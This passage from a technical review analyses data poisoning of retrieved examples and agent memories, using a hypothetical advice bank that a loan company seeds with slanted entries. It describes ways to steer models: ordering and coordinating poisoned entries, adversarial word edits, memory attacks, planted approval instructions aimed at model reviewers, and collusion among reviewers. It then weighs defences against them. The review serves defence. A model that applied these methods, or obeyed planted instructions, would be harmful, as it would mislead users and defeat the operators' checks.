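This result may not apply to a bank of advice, for two reasons. First, the models had been trained specifically against the behaviour that the harmful examples encouraged, which in the evidence account means low prior odds. Recommending one loan company does not go against such training, so GPT-OSS-20B's resistance might not extend to it. Second, the benign examples in these tests did not say what to do with a harmful request, whereas an honest entry on family loans gives a different answer to the same question as the poisoned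 entry. The first difference should make poisoned advice more effective than the harmful examples were and the second should make it less so, but the experiment does not show which effect is larger.

### Order and preference training

The position of the harmful examples had a large effect in three of the models. Dai and Patel arranged 32 benign and 32 harmful examples in five ways. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the new request, lower when the two kinds alternated or appeared in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by 35 percentage points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. The order made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

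If a system sorts retrieved examples by similarity and puts the closest match last, an attacker who copies the wording of a common question gets an example into the prompt and into its most influential position. The operator can change the order, but some example always has to come last. The effect of position may also be smaller with only five short examples than with 64.

Training may affect how much benign examples increase harmful compliance. Dai and Patel tested three versions of OLMo from successive stages of training. After the first stage, in which the model learned to imitate good responses, benign examples increased harmful compliance (*β*₂ = +0.092). After the next, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, the effect was no longer detectable (−0.011). The estimate for the final version was almost the same. This is some evidence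 that preference training separates general helpfulness from willingness to answer harmful requests, but it comes from a single family of models.

Dai and Patel also found that a model can copy one feature of an example and reject another. When every example's response began with "Answer:", Llama began 87% of its refusals the same way. Gemma almost never used the examples' opening words when it refused. An operator who checks whether answers look like the poisoned entry could therefore be misled, because the model might borrow the entry's style but ignore its advice, or adopt the advice in its own words.

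### Wrong labels and small edits

An example does not have to contain a wrong answer to do damage. In their 2024 tests, He and colleagues compared random labels with small edits to the text of correctly labelled examples. They searched for the edits that most changed the model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes from the prompt before it answers. They allowed themselves five changed words, five changed characters or five added tokens (words or pieces of words) per example. These are the accuracies on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a model must label positive or negative:

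| Examples in the prompt | Llama2-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Random labels | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Synonyms substituted | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| Characters changed | 26.8% | 86.1% |
| Tokens added at the end | 20.4% | 82.3% |

Random labels lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by only 6.5 points, while the edited examples lowered it to roughly 20%. Results were similar with two other prompt templates. Guessing would score about 50% on a task with two labels, so the edited examples did more than remove useful information. The model must often have given the opposite label, or neither.

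Part of the gap arises because a random label is right half the time when there are two possible labels. The rest may come from the difference between recognizing a task and learning a new one, which *Beyond Prediction* (2026) traces through earlier research. If the model can already judge film reviews, examples with wrong labels still indicate that this is the task. He and colleagues designed their edits to disrupt that recognition.

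These results are a historical starting point, not an estimate for current systems. The edits in the table affected every example in the pool. When He and colleagues edited only 10% of the pool, accuracy on Llama2-7B fell by a little over seven points, and at 20% it fell by about 15. GPT-4 lost far less accuracy than Llama2-7B, perhaps partly because the edits had been optimized on the smaller model. When GPT-4 paraphrased the examples first, accuracy on Llama2-7B recovered to 80% for edits that added tokens but only to 52% for edits that used synonyms. Paraphrasing every entry could therefore remove many odd strings of characters, but misleading word choices may survive.

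### Wrong answers in retrieved examples

He and colleagues drew their examples at random. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, compared random selection with similarity retrieval on six classification tasks, mainly using Llama-2-7B. They measured an attack by the share of the model's original accuracy that it destroyed. Retrieval made the model somewhat more robust when the attacker altered the query. When the attacker altered the examples, the results were mixed:

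| Change to the examples | Random selection | Similarity retrieval (three methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits to the text | 24% | 28–31% |
| Chosen labels swapped | 89% | 89–91% |
| Chosen labels swapped, overall mix of labels unchanged | 60% | 53–56% |
| Half of the examples replaced with irrelevant text | 4% | 5–6% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that models can rely too heavily on retrieved examples. The first row supports this, but the third is evidence against it, so similarity retrieval does not seem to make every attack on the examples worse. The difference between swapped labels and irrelevant text is much larger. It fits the evidence account well, because a relevant example with a false label provides evidence against the right answer, while an irrelevant example provides almost no evidence about the task.

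In the label-swapping tests, the attacker measured which labels most affected the model's answer to each query and changed them until the answer was wrong. A contributor to the advice assistant can't do this, because they have to submit an entry weeks before the query arrives and cannot adjust it afterwards. When Yu and colleagues reused attacks on other models, most worked less well, and the swapped labels had less effect on models trained to follow instructions.

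Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, ran tests closer to the advice assistant's case, because the models in their main tests wrote answers instead of choosing labels. They replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in a pool with wrong ones that were either unrelated to the question or plausible but false. On a set of science questions, with examples retrieved by similarity, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 69% to 49% when 60% of the answers were plausible but false, and to 29% when 60% were unrelated. In one illustration, an example gave "Earth" as the smallest unit of an organ, and the model then gave "Earth" as the smallest unit of living things.

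When the pool contained wrong answers, prompts with eight examples mostly did worse than prompts with two. Retrieval, which picks examples that closely match the question, also lost much of its advantage, because a close match helps the model only if its answer is correct. On GeoQuery, a task that turns questions about geography into database queries, retrieval raised the score from 28% to 44% with a clean pool. When 60% of the answers were unrelated to their questions, it scored 10%, compared with 14% for random selection.

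Gao and colleagues also tested classification and found that wrong labels hardly affected accuracy when the software picked examples at random, but reduced accuracy substantially when the software picked them by similarity. Earlier findings that models tolerate wrong labels therefore may not apply to a system that retrieves its examples.

Both 2024 papers relied mainly on Llama 2 and other models of its generation, so their exact percentages are unlikely to hold for current models. The wrong answers in Gao and colleagues' pools were also simulated mistakes, not an attacker's work. Dai and Patel's tests on newer models concern refusals rather than wrong answers, so they do not replicate the earlier results. They do confirm that models can still follow bad examples in a prompt, and that some resist far better than others.

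### Examples that fit together

The formula with *r* and *q* treats each example as a separate piece of evidence. Mahbub and colleagues found that it also matters how well the examples fit together. They define coherence as the degree to which a model can predict each example's label from all the others. For instance, if the examples are a country's answers to survey questions, they are coherent when they look like the views of one population.

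To separate the effect of coherence from that of accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues randomly altered the coherent labels that a model had inferred, leaving the questions unchanged. They kept only altered sets whose accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original's but whose labels fitted together less well. On two collections of survey questions, one about countries and the other about American political groups, Llama-3.1-70B predicted a group's other answers about eight points better with the coherent sets than with the incoherent ones. On the country questions, the incoherent sets helped no more than a bare description of the country. The gains from coherence were smaller on two other tasks, one of which involved writing open-ended answers.

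A plausible explanation, based on the evidence account, is that coherent examples all point to the same persona, while incoherent ones point to several, so their effects partly cancel.

An attacker who coordinates poisoned entries could exploit this, although that is an inference, since the experiment involved no attack. Honest contributors to the advice assistant will disagree about whether to lend the brother money, give it as a gift, or refuse. One person writing ten entries can make them all express the same outlook, for example that families should keep money matters formal and use a professional lender. If the software retrieves three of these along with two honest entries that disagree with each other, the poisoned ones may have more influence than their number alone suggests.

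There are also reasons to doubt a large gain. Mahbub and colleagues varied the coherence of the whole set of examples, whereas an attacker usually controls only part of a prompt. Poisoned entries that agree with each other but conflict with the honest ones could make the whole set less coherent. The coherent labels in the experiment also came from a model's own expectations about each group, so they may have worked by bringing out what the model already knew. A model has no such knowledge to support a recommendation of an obscure loan company. A direct test would compare ten coordinated entries with ten unrelated ones of similar quality, in a pool that also holds honest entries.

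### What a reviewer can miss in a single entry

A reviewer reading submissions one at a time can judge whether each is true, sensible and suitably worded, but a submission's effect on the model's answers depends partly on things the entry itself doesn't show. Suppose three accounts submit advice about family loans. The first says that formal terms prevent resentment, the second describes a good experience with a named loan company, and the third advises getting a quote there before asking a sister for money. A careful reviewer might approve all three. In the invented example with prior odds of 1 to 10, one such entry among five steers the answer 2% of the time, but three together steer it 99% of the time.

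The reviewer may also misjudge which entries are dangerous. An obviously wrong label can do little harm in a randomly sampled classification prompt, while an edited example with the right label can do a great deal. He and colleagues used Llama2-7B to score the film-review examples for perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Clean examples averaged 5.5 and those with substituted synonyms averaged 6.7, a difference that a person reading quickly could easily miss.

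An approval can also go out of date, because the entry may later appear beside new submissions, the operator may reorder the examples in the prompt, or a new model may respond to the same examples differently. Llama and Gemma moved in opposite directions with the same mix of examples, so a check on the old model would not show how the new one behaves.

A reviewer would learn more from seeing each submission beside the entries the software is likely to retrieve with it, and from comparing the model's answers with and without the submission. Gao and colleagues automated part of this comparison. Their method checks whether the model predicts an example less well than its nearest neighbours, and if so replaces it with a neighbour the model predicts better. With similarity retrieval and unrelated wrong answers, this raised the average score on four tasks by ten points when 60% of the pool was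 wrong, but by only about one point when 90% was. The method works best when most of the neighbours are correct, and on a topic with few entries, ten coordinated submissions could easily be the majority.

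## Review before an example is admitted

A review gate is a check that an example must pass before the software can retrieve it. It lowers the chance that a poisoned example reaches the searchable part of the pool, but it doesn't change how often the software retrieves the poisoned examples that pass or how closely the model follows them. Every gate also rejects some legitimate examples, which leaves the pool with fewer good examples to compete with any poisoned ones that remain.

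### One submission, step by step

Suppose someone submits the loan-company entry to the advice assistant.

At submission, the software records the text, the account and the time. It can confirm that the entry has both a question and an answer, but not who is behind the account.

The entry then goes into **quarantine**, a store that retrieval doesn't search. This gives related submissions time to arrive, so the operator may see, for example, three accounts promoting the same company in one week. Quarantine doesn't detect anything by itself, and an attacker can make the pattern harder to notice by spreading the submissions over months. Honest contributors also have to wait for their entries to be admitted.

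**Automatic checks** search for links, company names, hidden characters and near-copies of other entries. They cost almost nothing to run and would probably catch ten close paraphrases of one question. They can't detect slanted advice written in ordinary sentences, and no filter based only on content is guaranteed to stop every attack.

Next, a human or model reviewer judges whether the advice is sensible. A careful person might wonder why a loan between relatives needs a commercial lender. But the reviewer still has to guess how the entry will affect the assistant's answers.

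A **trial** measures that effect by comparing the answers to a set of test queries with and without the new entry. It can't expose an entry that takes effect only when a query contains a trigger phrase, if no test query contains that phrase. It can also easily miss weak effects. In the earlier invented example, one slanted entry among five steered about 2% of answers, so most trials of 20 queries would miss it. The operator should also test pending entries on the same topic together, since three slanted entries steered 99% of answers.

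On release, the software starts retrieving the entry, perhaps for a small share of users at first. Real queries will include some that the operator didn't think to test, but a user who receives a plausible recommendation for a loan company has little reason to complain.

A later **dispute** sends the entry back to be reviewed again. Disputes can use information that didn't exist at the time of the first review, such as news that the company defrauded its customers. To raise one, somebody has to trace a bad answer to the entry behind it. Users see only the answer, so the software has to log which entries it put in each prompt.

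### What a model can catch from the text

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a simple reviewer against MINJA, their attack on shared agent memories. The model read each input and decided whether to flag it. One version of its instructions described the medical attack, in which the input suggests that one patient's data is under another's name. A general version told it to flag anything that might contain a risk.

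| Agent and data | Poisoned inputs caught, medical prompt | Poisoned inputs caught, general prompt | Clean inputs flagged, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping agent | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question-answering agent | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The medical prompt worked very well against the attack it described but was useless against the others. The general prompt caught some attacks in every test, but it also flagged two-thirds of the clean inputs on MIMIC-III. The questions in that dataset ask about individual patients, which a model told to flag any risk may treat as a privacy risk. Dong and colleagues also found that the vectors of the poisoned and clean stored records were too intermingled for a similarity filter to separate, as one would expect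 from an attack that imitates legitimate queries.

Suppose the general prompt's rates held for a human-written bank that receives 10,000 submissions, 100 of them poisoned, and rejects everything the model flags.

| Rates taken from | Poisoned entries admitted | Clean entries rejected | Poison among admitted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 0 | 1.00% |
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 9 | 6,732 | 0.28% |
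| EHRAgent, eICU | 10 | 594 | 0.11% |
| Shopping agent | 61 | 0 | 0.61% |
| Question-answering agent | 68 | 396 | 0.71% |

The MIMIC-III gate admits slightly fewer poisoned entries than the eICU gate, but it rejects so many clean ones that the poisoned share of its pool is more than twice as high. The shopping gate rejects no clean entries but admits most of the poisoned ones. Its false-alarm rate of zero is also uncertain. If the true rate were almost 6%, 50 tries would still produce no false alarms about one time in 20, and the gate would reject more than 500 clean entries.

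The losses matter most on small topics. In the earlier case of ten poisoned and 20 honest entries about lending to relatives, the MIMIC-III gate would leave about one poisoned entry and six honest ones, and the shopping gate about six and 20. With five examples per prompt, about 71% of prompts on the topic would contain poison under the first gate and 76% under the second, compared with 89% under no gate. By this measure, the stricter gate achieves surprisingly little. But the attack in the invented example worked because several poisoned entries appeared together, and the stricter gate does prevent that. About 6% of prompts would still contain three or more poisoned entries under the shopping gate, compared with none under the MIMIC-III gate.

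An operator can't know in advance which row of the table a new pool will resemble. To find out, the operator needs labelled submissions from that pool, including poisoned ones written for its subject. The tests above all used inputs to agents, where the attacker had to include a suspicious redirection. Slanted family advice needs no such redirection, so a model reviewer may well catch less of it.

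### Trust scores

Many gates combine several checks into a score, so the operator can choose how strict to be. Sunil and colleagues gave every record that a medical agent proposed to save a trust score between 0 and 1. A model judged whether the agent's code was safe and relevant to the question. Further checks compared the answer with the correct one in the dataset and searched for typical attack phrases, such as an instruction to use a different patient's number. The researchers ran the test twice, each time with 101 poisoned queries and a single model serving as both the agent and its guard.

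With GPT-4o-mini, the gate rejected all 23 records that reached it, so the memory stayed free of poison but also empty. None of the records scored above 0.4. The evaluation matched only two of them to poisoned queries, and an earlier filter had probably stopped many others.

With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the gate accepted 82 of 151 records, all with a perfect score of 1.0, but 54 of the accepted records were poisoned. The rejected records all scored 0.4 or less, and an operator who looked only at this wide gap in scores might have concluded that the gate was working well.

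Adjusting the threshold could have let GPT-4o-mini's gate admit some records, but it could not have fixed Gemini's, where poisoned and clean records had the same score. A second filter, applied at retrieval, would have kept all 82 for the same reason. These problems arose even though the system had access to correct answers that a deployed agent would lack. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking claims against an independent database, so that a record redirecting one patient to another would have to agree with the hospital's own files. The advice assistant could use such a check to find out whether a loan company has a licence, but not whether a brother should borrow from it.

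### Checking an entry against its source or its neighbours

A gate can also check whether the material behind an entry supports it. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applies this check to facts that an agent extracts from conversations. A model rates five times how strongly the available context supports a fact, and the gate admits the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7. Zhang and Li tested the gate on long, real conversations. For each true fact, they planted a false version with one detail changed, such as the country a person had moved from.

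Half of the candidates were therefore false. Of the facts the gate admitted, 34.1% were false on one set of conversations and 36.7% on the other. On the first set, the gate rejected 42% of the correct facts, many of which the speakers had only implied or spread over several turns. On the second, it kept 93% of the correct facts but, judging by the published rates, also admitted slightly more than half of the false ones. These results came from Qwen2.5-32B. Llama-3.3-70B did better on the first set, where 19.0% of the admitted facts were false and 32% of the correct facts were rejected.

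The researchers had already stored the correct version of every fact for the gate to check against, which an open bank would rarely have. The errors were planted, and no attacker was trying to get past the check. Somebody who controls the source can write it to support the false claim. Zhang and Li warn that users may mistake a test of consistency for a test of truth.

Comparing an entry with others on the same topic can go badly wrong when most of them are false. Yet this is the obvious way to check personal advice, which often has no source. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer the same question 150 times. Each time, it read eight records from a small store and added its answer as a new one. They also tried a gate that admitted answers only if they agreed with the majority. When one of the ten starting records was false, the gate helped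 or made no difference. When nine were false, all five models ended with a store that was about 99% false. Without the gate, roughly a fifth of 220 runs recovered, because the agent gave enough correct answers to outnumber the false records.

This experiment involved facts and no attacker, but something similar could happen with a thinly covered topic in the advice bank. If ten coordinated entries get in before honest contributors have written more than two or three, a gate that requires agreement with neighbouring entries will start rejecting the honest ones. Such disagreement is a good reason to have a person look at an entry, but not to reject it automatically.

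Some admission controls select mainly for usefulness. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) combines a model's estimate of an item's future use with simpler signals, such as its content type. On a benchmark of long conversations, it achieved an F1 score of 0.583 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both wrongly admitted and wrongly rejected items, and it was 31% faster than systems that leave the whole decision to a language model. However, selecting for usefulness is weak protection against poison. Zhang and Li point out that a false entry can be just as relevant and recent as a true one. A poisoned entry on a popular topic with little coverage might score unusually well because it fills a gap.

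Leaving a doubtful entry out seems safer than admitting it with a label warning the model to disregard it. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) provides some evidence for this, although its tests used memories of users' preferences rather than poison. In one version, the prompt contained memories annotated with how they should influence the answer, and an instruction to acknowledge them without adopting them. The model still failed in 42.5% of 200 cases that tested whether memories from one domain affected another. Stricter admission, with the presentation unchanged, cut failures by 17.5 percentage points.

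### What strict admission is worth over time

A good admission rule can help an agent more as its memory fills up. Xiong and colleagues compared four admission rules on their three agents. The strict rule was meant to represent a human reviewer, but they simulated it by comparing each output with the known correct answer.

| Admission rule | EHRAgent, accuracy | AgentDriver, success rate | Network-attack agent, accuracy |
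|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the starting memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents performed worse when every example was added than when none were, although the difference was tiny for the network-attack agent. Model approval helped EHRAgent a great deal, even though the "approval" was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. For AgentDriver, a separate model judged each planned path, but the agent still performed worse than when no examples were added.

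The two selective rules left AgentDriver with memories of almost the same size, 1,161 and 1,178 entries, so the 14-point gap between them must come from which entries they admitted, not how many. An operator therefore can't judge a gate by its rejection rate.

Xiong and colleagues also reran AgentDriver's tasks with the same retrieved records but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Strict admission performed worse than this corrected memory at first and overtook it after roughly 2,000 tasks, about the length of the whole test. The two looser rules kept falling further behind the corrected version as errors spread from one record to the next. The crossover is a single result on one agent, so it doesn't show that strict admission will generally beat a memory of correct records.

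None of these tests included an attacker, but they show that selection is worthwhile even without one if the gate can check whether an answer is correct. A bank of human advice has no answer key, so somebody has to judge what to admit.

### Sealed votes and newcomers

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a way for many reviewers to make that judgement together. The protocol is for knowledge bases that AI agents write and review, but it borrows heavily from Wikipedia and other human platforms. Each entry is in one of six states: proposed, under review, active, disputed, superseded or retracted. Only a central program can move an entry between states, and time limits prevent entries from waiting in review indefinitely.

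A newcomer's submissions go into a separate queue for closer scrutiny, and newcomers can't review or dispute entries until they have built a record. By default, a proposed entry becomes active if no established member objects within a few hours. An objection leads to an optional discussion and then a vote. Votes stay sealed until voting ends so that reviewers can't copy one another. Each vote is weighted by the voter's reputation.

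Johnson tested part of this design in a simulation with 100 agents, which were simple programs with fixed habits. Some judged honestly, some approved everything, some copied the most reputable voter, and some built up trust to exploit it later. Honest agents made up 40% of the total in the moderate scenario and 25% in the stress scenario. Half of the 1,000 entries in each run were good by definition. Precision is the share of accepted entries that were good.

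| Rule | Precision, moderate | Precision, stress |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |
| One highly reputed curator decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Full protocol without sealed votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |

The protocol did somewhat better than a majority vote, and its advantage grew under stress. Without sealed votes, it did worse than the majority vote in both scenarios. Much of that effect depends on Johnson's assumption that a tenth of the agents copy the top voter whenever they can see the vote. Discussion before the vote made no significant difference, but the simulation represented it only as a small boost to accuracy.

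This was a simulation with quality scores fixed in advance, and it left several parts of the design untested. No agent broke the rules often enough to trigger a sanction, so removing sanctions changed nothing, and no agent reached the limit on disputes. The simulation also left out arbitration and, more importantly, the default route in which silence counts as approval. That route could be the easiest for an attacker, because nobody may be watching a quiet topic during those few hours.

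### Evidence from human reviewers

Johnson also replayed human ratings from Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate corrections to posts. The sample contained 1,670 notes with 202,315 ratings, about 121 per note. A simple majority vote over the ratings matched the platform's final decision on 99.1% of the notes, and the protocol matched it on 98.9%.

| Ratings per note | Notes | Majority vote | Protocol |
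|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 198 | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 16–50 | 512 | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 51–200 | 738 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| More than 200 | 222 | 98.2% | 95.0% |

Weighting by reputation may help a little when there are few ratings, but the difference in the first row is about three notes. With plenty of ratings, it did harm. The first row is the most relevant because five ratings would already be a lot for most entries in an advice bank.

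These percentages are weak evidence of whether people can recognise bad content. High agreement was likely because the platform based its decisions on users' ratings. The sample also contained only notes that ended up as "helpful" or "not helpful", while the hardest cases for an advice bank would be entries that reviewers can't agree on. A better test would mix known poisoned entries into a human reviewer's normal queue and count how many get through.

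### The reviewers' workload

If a person needs two minutes to review an entry properly, reviewing 10,000 submissions once would take about 333 hours. With five reviewers per entry, as in Johnson's simulation, it would take nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a year's work for one full-time employee. Zhang and Li's five ratings took at most 0.36 seconds per fact, so 10,000 facts would take at most about an hour.

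A model could read every entry and send only the flagged ones to people. At the eICU rates, people would receive about 680 entries, roughly one in eight of them poisoned. They could read those in 23 hours and approve most of the 594 clean entries that the model alone would have rejected. At the MIMIC-III rates, they would receive about 6,800 entries, one in 75 of them poisoned. Under both sets of rates, about ten poisoned entries would enter the pool without a person reading them.

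The operator can reduce that risk by also sending human reviewers some unflagged entries, chosen by topic. A submission deserves human review, even if the model didn't flag it, when many users ask about its subject and few entries cover it. A new entry on houseplants probably doesn't need that review if the pool already has hundreds on the subject.

### Collusion

Review does not protect the pool if the attacker is the reviewer. In Dong and colleagues' shopping tests, the agent saved only runs that its user would judge satisfactory. The attacker was the user for the poisoned records, and more than 96% of the attack queries left one despite this check. Feedback from the person who submitted an entry should therefore not count towards its approval.

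When several reviewers vote on an entry, the way they are chosen affects how easily an attacker can get it admitted. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of a large pool of reviewers, the software draws five at random, and a majority decides. If honest reviewers always reject the attacker's entry, it will be admitted about 0.9% of the time. If the attacker controls 20% of the pool, this rises to 5.8%, or about one submission in 17, and the attacker can keep submitting. If reviewers choose what to review, three accomplices can all pick the same entry and form a majority.

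Johnson's protocol lets any established member review any proposal, but the simulation assigned reviewers at random. Its precision figures therefore don't measure how well the protocol would resist a group that chooses which proposals to review. Sealed votes wouldn't stop such a group, because its members can agree on their votes beforehand. Johnson acknowledges that a coordinated group may be impossible to detect when each member follows the rules. Random assignment would at least require an attacker to control a substantial share of all reviewers, and how hard that is depends on the limits on multiple accounts.

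### Model reviewers that make the same mistakes

Adding model reviewers helps a gate catch more poisoned entries only if the reviewers don't all miss the same ones. At the eICU rates, one reviewer misses about one poisoned entry in ten. If three reviewers made independent errors and any of them could reject an entry, only about one poisoned entry in 900 would get past all three, though the gate would also reject about 17% of clean entries instead of 6%. If all three missed the same poisoned entries, the gate would still miss about one in ten.

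Copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case. On their synthetic test, Zhang and Li varied how many times the gate asked the same model to rate each fact. With Qwen2.5-32B, the share of admitted facts that were false fell only from 6.9% with one rating to 5.6% with ten. Changing the model made a much larger difference, as the share stayed at 0.2% with Llama-3.3-70B. Repeated ratings average out a model's random variation, but not a mistake it makes every time.

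Using the same model for the assistant and the reviewer adds another problem. In Sunil and colleagues' second run, Gemini wrote the poisoned records under the attack's influence and then gave them perfect scores. A submission can also contain an instruction for a model reviewer to approve it, as Johnson notes. An instruction that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

Reviewer models from different developers should share fewer errors, though models trained on similar text may still share some. The operator can measure this by submitting known poisoned entries and counting how often two reviewers miss the same one. If each misses 10% and they err independently, about 1% of the entries should get past both. If 8% get past both, the second reviewer adds very little, and the money would be better spent on a human reviewer.

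## Provenance records and verified pools

Slanted advice written in ordinary sentences is hard for a reviewer to detect from the text alone. A provenance record adds evidence by showing who or what produced an entry, through which channel, when, and from which earlier entries. An operator can use these records to decide how far to trust each entry. A verified pool is stricter and serves only entries whose origin and content an accountable party has approved.

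### What to record

For the advice assistant's loan-company entry, a useful record would have these fields:

| Field | In this example | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text, or a hash of it | the question and answer as submitted | detect later changes |
| Account and session | one account, one login | find the contributor's other entries |
| Channel | the public web form | set a starting level of trust |
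| Time of submission | a Tuesday in March | notice a burst of similar entries |
| Earlier entries behind it, and what changed | none | extend distrust of a source to whatever came from it |
| Approval | reviewer, date, version, grounds, expiry | know whom to ask and when to look again |
| Prompts that included it | a log that grows with use | trace a bad answer back to its examples |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. Any change to the text produces a different one.

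Software has to fill in most of these fields, because contributors who wrote their own records could claim any origin. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent memory in which the platform, not the language model, writes the fields for source, trust level and past transformations. A memory containing the phrase "user-confirmed" gains no authority unless the platform also recorded a confirmation.

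*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported records that would reveal tampering. It also distinguishes influence from support, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. This distinction applies to the last field in the table. An operator can use a log of prompts to see which entries could have influenced an answer, but not whether any of them justified it.

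### Three claims about one entry

An operator might want a record to show that nobody has altered an entry, that it came from a named source, and that its content is right. A signature can support the first two claims, but it is not evidence that the content is right.

Suppose the server signs the loan-company entry when it arrives, using the method that Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, proposes for agent memories. The server holds a secret key *K* and computes a tag:

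$$\tau=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{content}\,\Vert\,\text{session}\,\Vert\,\text{timestamp})$$

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a text to produce a tag, here 256 bits long. The double bars mean that the server joins the three items end to end. Before the software uses an entry, it recomputes the tag and leaves the entry out if the result doesn't match the stored tag.

If someone later breaks into the database and replaces the loan company's name with another, the old tag no longer matches the text. An attacker without the key would have to guess the new tag, so a matching tag is strong evidence that the text is the one the server signed.

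The tag is weaker evidence about the source, because it shows only that the entry passed through the signing service in a particular session. With a session log, the operator can trace the entry to an account, but someone may have stolen the owner's password, or the owner may have just opened the account under a false name. If contributors signed with their own private keys, each signature would link an entry to a key, and the operator would still have to find out who held it.

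The tag is not evidence that the advice is good. The function accepts any text, so the server would produce a valid tag whether the company charged 5% interest or 400%.

Even the claim about alteration has gaps. The formula covers the text but not the vector that the software uses for retrieval, so an attacker who could edit stored vectors might make an approved entry appear in prompts on unrelated subjects while its tag remained valid. Tags on individual entries also can't show that someone has deleted other entries or restored a copy of one that the operator removed. A log in which each record includes a hash of the previous record helps, because nobody can rewrite its history without detection. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses such a log for memory writes and for decisions about what an agent may do.

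### What signing stopped and what it let through

Sharma tested signing on a simulated company assistant that answers employees' questions about policies such as expense limits and data retention. The assistant's memory began with ten signed, legitimate policy entries, and the attacker then inserted up to three false ones. In each of 15 scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 served as the assistant and also judged whether the assistant gave the false answer.

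| How the poison entered | No defence | Text filter | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly to the database, unsigned | 93–100% | 87–100% | 0% |
| Submitted by a legitimate user, signed as normal | 93–100% | not tested | 93–100% |

The zero success rate follows almost directly from the design, because the software discards unsigned entries before the model receives them. The result still shows that the check works regardless of how an entry is worded. One set of false policies, which Sharma wrote to get past the text filter, succeeded in all 15 scenarios with the filter and in none with signing. The assistant still answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly.

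Signing had no effect on poison from a legitimate user, because the server signed it like everything else. This case matters more for many attacks on agent memories. Sharma calls the unsigned attacks "MINJA-style", but MINJA works through ordinary queries, and the agent saves the bad records itself. When Sharma ran an attack of that kind on the live agent, the agent wrote and signed the poison, which became available for retrieval in all 150 trials. Without a defence, 65.3% of those trials ended in the false answer. Sharma relies on a second component, which uses random sampling and voting, to deal with signed poison.

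Signing would therefore have stopped the attacker in *AgentPoison* who writes directly to a memory, provided the attacker could not access the signing service. It would do little to protect the advice assistant, where the attacker fills in the same form as everyone else. There, it would mainly let the operator trust the account and time in each record when investigating a suspicious group of entries.

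Signing also fails if an attacker can write to the store without going through the signing service, or controls the service and can sign anything. Sharma recommends changing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates every earlier entry. An agent might manage without its old memories, but the operator of an advice bank would have to re-sign its entries. If the operator did this automatically, poisoned entries already in the bank would get valid new tags.

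### Can a filter work from content alone?

Sharma also presents a theorem about filters that look at a stored entry *m* and a query *q*, consider only their content, and always return the same yes or no:

$$f(m,q)\in\{0,1\}$$

The theorem assumes that for any query and any required degree of similarity, some fluent text has a vector at least that close to the query's. It also assumes an attacker with unlimited resources who can adapt to the filter. Under these assumptions, some poisoned entry will always get through, so no such filter can guarantee a limit on the attack's worst-case success.

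In the proof, the attacker starts with a long, fluent text on the subject of the query, which makes it similar enough for the software to retrieve. They then add a false claim, which hardly changes the vector because it is a small part of the text. In the advice assistant, the attacker could skip this last step and put the false claim in the answer, which the ranking ignores.

The proof establishes less than the theorem states, because the assumption guarantees that the poisoned entry resembles the query but not that the filter accepts it. A filter that rejects every entry is deterministic and uses only an entry's content, yet it blocks all poisoned entries. The same is true of a more useful filter that accepts only texts on a fixed list of approved entries.

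A narrower version does hold. A filter that accepts a true entry must also accept a false one if it has no information that distinguishes them. "Expenses above $5,000 need approval" and "Expenses above $50,000 need approval" are equally fluent and relevant, and only someone who knows the policy can tell which is right. Slanted advice is even harder to filter, since there may be no policy to check it against.

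Even this version concerns the worst case, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many real attacks a filter would catch. It also doesn't follow that provenance is the only alternative, because, as Sharma notes, the theorem doesn't apply to randomized methods that ignore content, including SMSR's second component. Provenance helps by adding information about origin that the text lacks, so it separates the two expense policies only if the false one came from a less trustworthy source.

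### Trust capped by origin

Signing sorts entries into valid and invalid. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, instead gives each piece of information a degree of trust. The system, Nous, stores facts, not worked examples. For a question such as which database a project uses, it keeps a probability for each possible answer and updates these probabilities with every new observation. The weight of an observation depends on its reliability:

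$$r=\min(\text{provenance},\ \text{content})$$

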